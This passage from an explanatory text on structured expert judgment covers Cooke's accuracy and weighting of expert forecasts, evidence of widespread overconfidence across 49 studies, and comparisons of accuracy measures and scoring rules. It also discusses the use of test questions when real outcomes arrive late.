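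The analyst compares these expected shares, pi, with the observed shares, si, by calculating

2N Σsi ln(si / pi),

where N is the number of questions. He then finds the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is her statistical accuracy. With ten questions, an expert with two true values below her range, three in each middle interval and two above gets about 0.10. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, she gets about 0.002.

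An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy multiplied by the information score described earlier, and experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight. The quadratic score is less strict about accuracy, because enough resolution can outweigh any calibration error. But it can be calculated for each question, while statistical accuracy can only be calculated over a set of questions. Cooke acknowledges that the usual ten questions reveal only large differences between experts.

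### How experts performed

Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, on subjects ranging from ice sheets to food poisoning. Each expert answered between 7 and 21 test questions. True values landed in the extreme tails of the experts' distributions far too often, the usual sign of overconfidence.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that about three quarters of the experts in these studies would fail a test of accuracy at the 5% level, which only one in twenty accurate experts should fail. Some may have failed because their estimates were consistently too high or too low, but the large number of true values in the tails of their distributions suggests that overconfidence was the main cause.

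Giving estimates close to the truth was largely a separate skill from judging how uncertain those estimates were. In each study, Nane and Cooke identified the expert whose medians had the smallest average percentage error. Half of these experts had a statistical accuracy of 0.02 or less. They gave unusually narrow ranges, and the true values fell outside those ranges too often.

Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, compared five ways of measuring accuracy. They used 6,864 forecasts by 530 experts from the same 49 studies, so their results don't independently confirm the overconfidence. Four of the measures use the exact percentile at which each true value fell, which requires a full curve through the expert's quantiles. For the curve, they tried a stepped distribution, which spreads probability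 evenly between quantiles, and a smooth one called the metalog.

| Measure | Experts passing at the 5% level, stepped | Experts passing, smooth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (Cooke's measure) | 27% | 27% | Ignores where values fall within an interval |
| Continuous ranked probability score, rescaled | 32% | 18% | Misses estimates that are consistently too high or low, and rewards underconfidence |
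| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% | Depends heavily on the assumed curve |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% | Less sensitive to overconfidence |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% | Less sensitive to overconfidence |

The share of experts who pass therefore ranges from 17% to 62%, depending on the measure and the curve. The curve matters mainly in the tails, where the experts gave no quantiles. Rongen and colleagues recommend keeping Cooke's measure as the default, partly because it needs no assumption about the curve. Even under the most lenient measure, 38% of the experts fail, so the finding that many were inaccurate does not depend on which measure is used.

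Different scoring rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who had forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events. The correlation between their ranks under the Brier and logarithmic scores was only 0.15, far below the 0.991 that Bickel found for students' exam totals. One volunteer came third under the Brier score but last under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalized a few extreme forecasts that proved wrong. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, but an analyst should choose the rule before seeing the results.

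### When outcomes arrive late or never

An analyst who asks about sea level in 2100 can't wait until then to check the estimates. The movement test from the previous section doesn't require knowing the outcome, but it checks only whether people update consistently. To check accuracy, the analyst can add test questions like those in Cooke's model. In one study, 48 experts on food poisoning estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, while the true number was 200.

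The test questions should use categories and the quadratic payment, as the real questions do. The analyst can then run the shortfall test on the answers and pay the experts straight away.

Good test questions are hard to find because they have to resemble the real ones, and the experts must not already know the answers. Cooke and colleagues report that finding them takes deep knowledge of the subject and recommend including a specialist on the analyst's team. With only ten questions, luck can also affect the result a lot. If an expert gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) every time and the answer she favours is right only six times out of ten, her test result is 1.58, too low to count as clear evidence of overconfidence.

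Asking more experts the same questions doesn't solve this problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. Twenty answers to one question therefore provide far less evidence than twenty independent tests.

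The largest doubt is whether experts who do well on test questions also do well on the real ones. Cooke and colleagues looked for lasting differences between experts by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only luck, swapping should have no effect on average. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance would produce only two or three such studies.

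They also set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. In 42 studies, the weighted combination had a better overall score (accuracy multiplied by information) than an equally weighted one. The gain came from narrower distributions, since average accuracy was slightly lower.

Both results show only that an expert's performance carries over from one test question to another. Whether it also carries over from last year's laboratory results to the climate in 2100 depends on how closely the test questions resemble the real ones. Reputation is still not a good substitute for testing. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that neither credentials nor recommendations from colleagues correlate with the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts.
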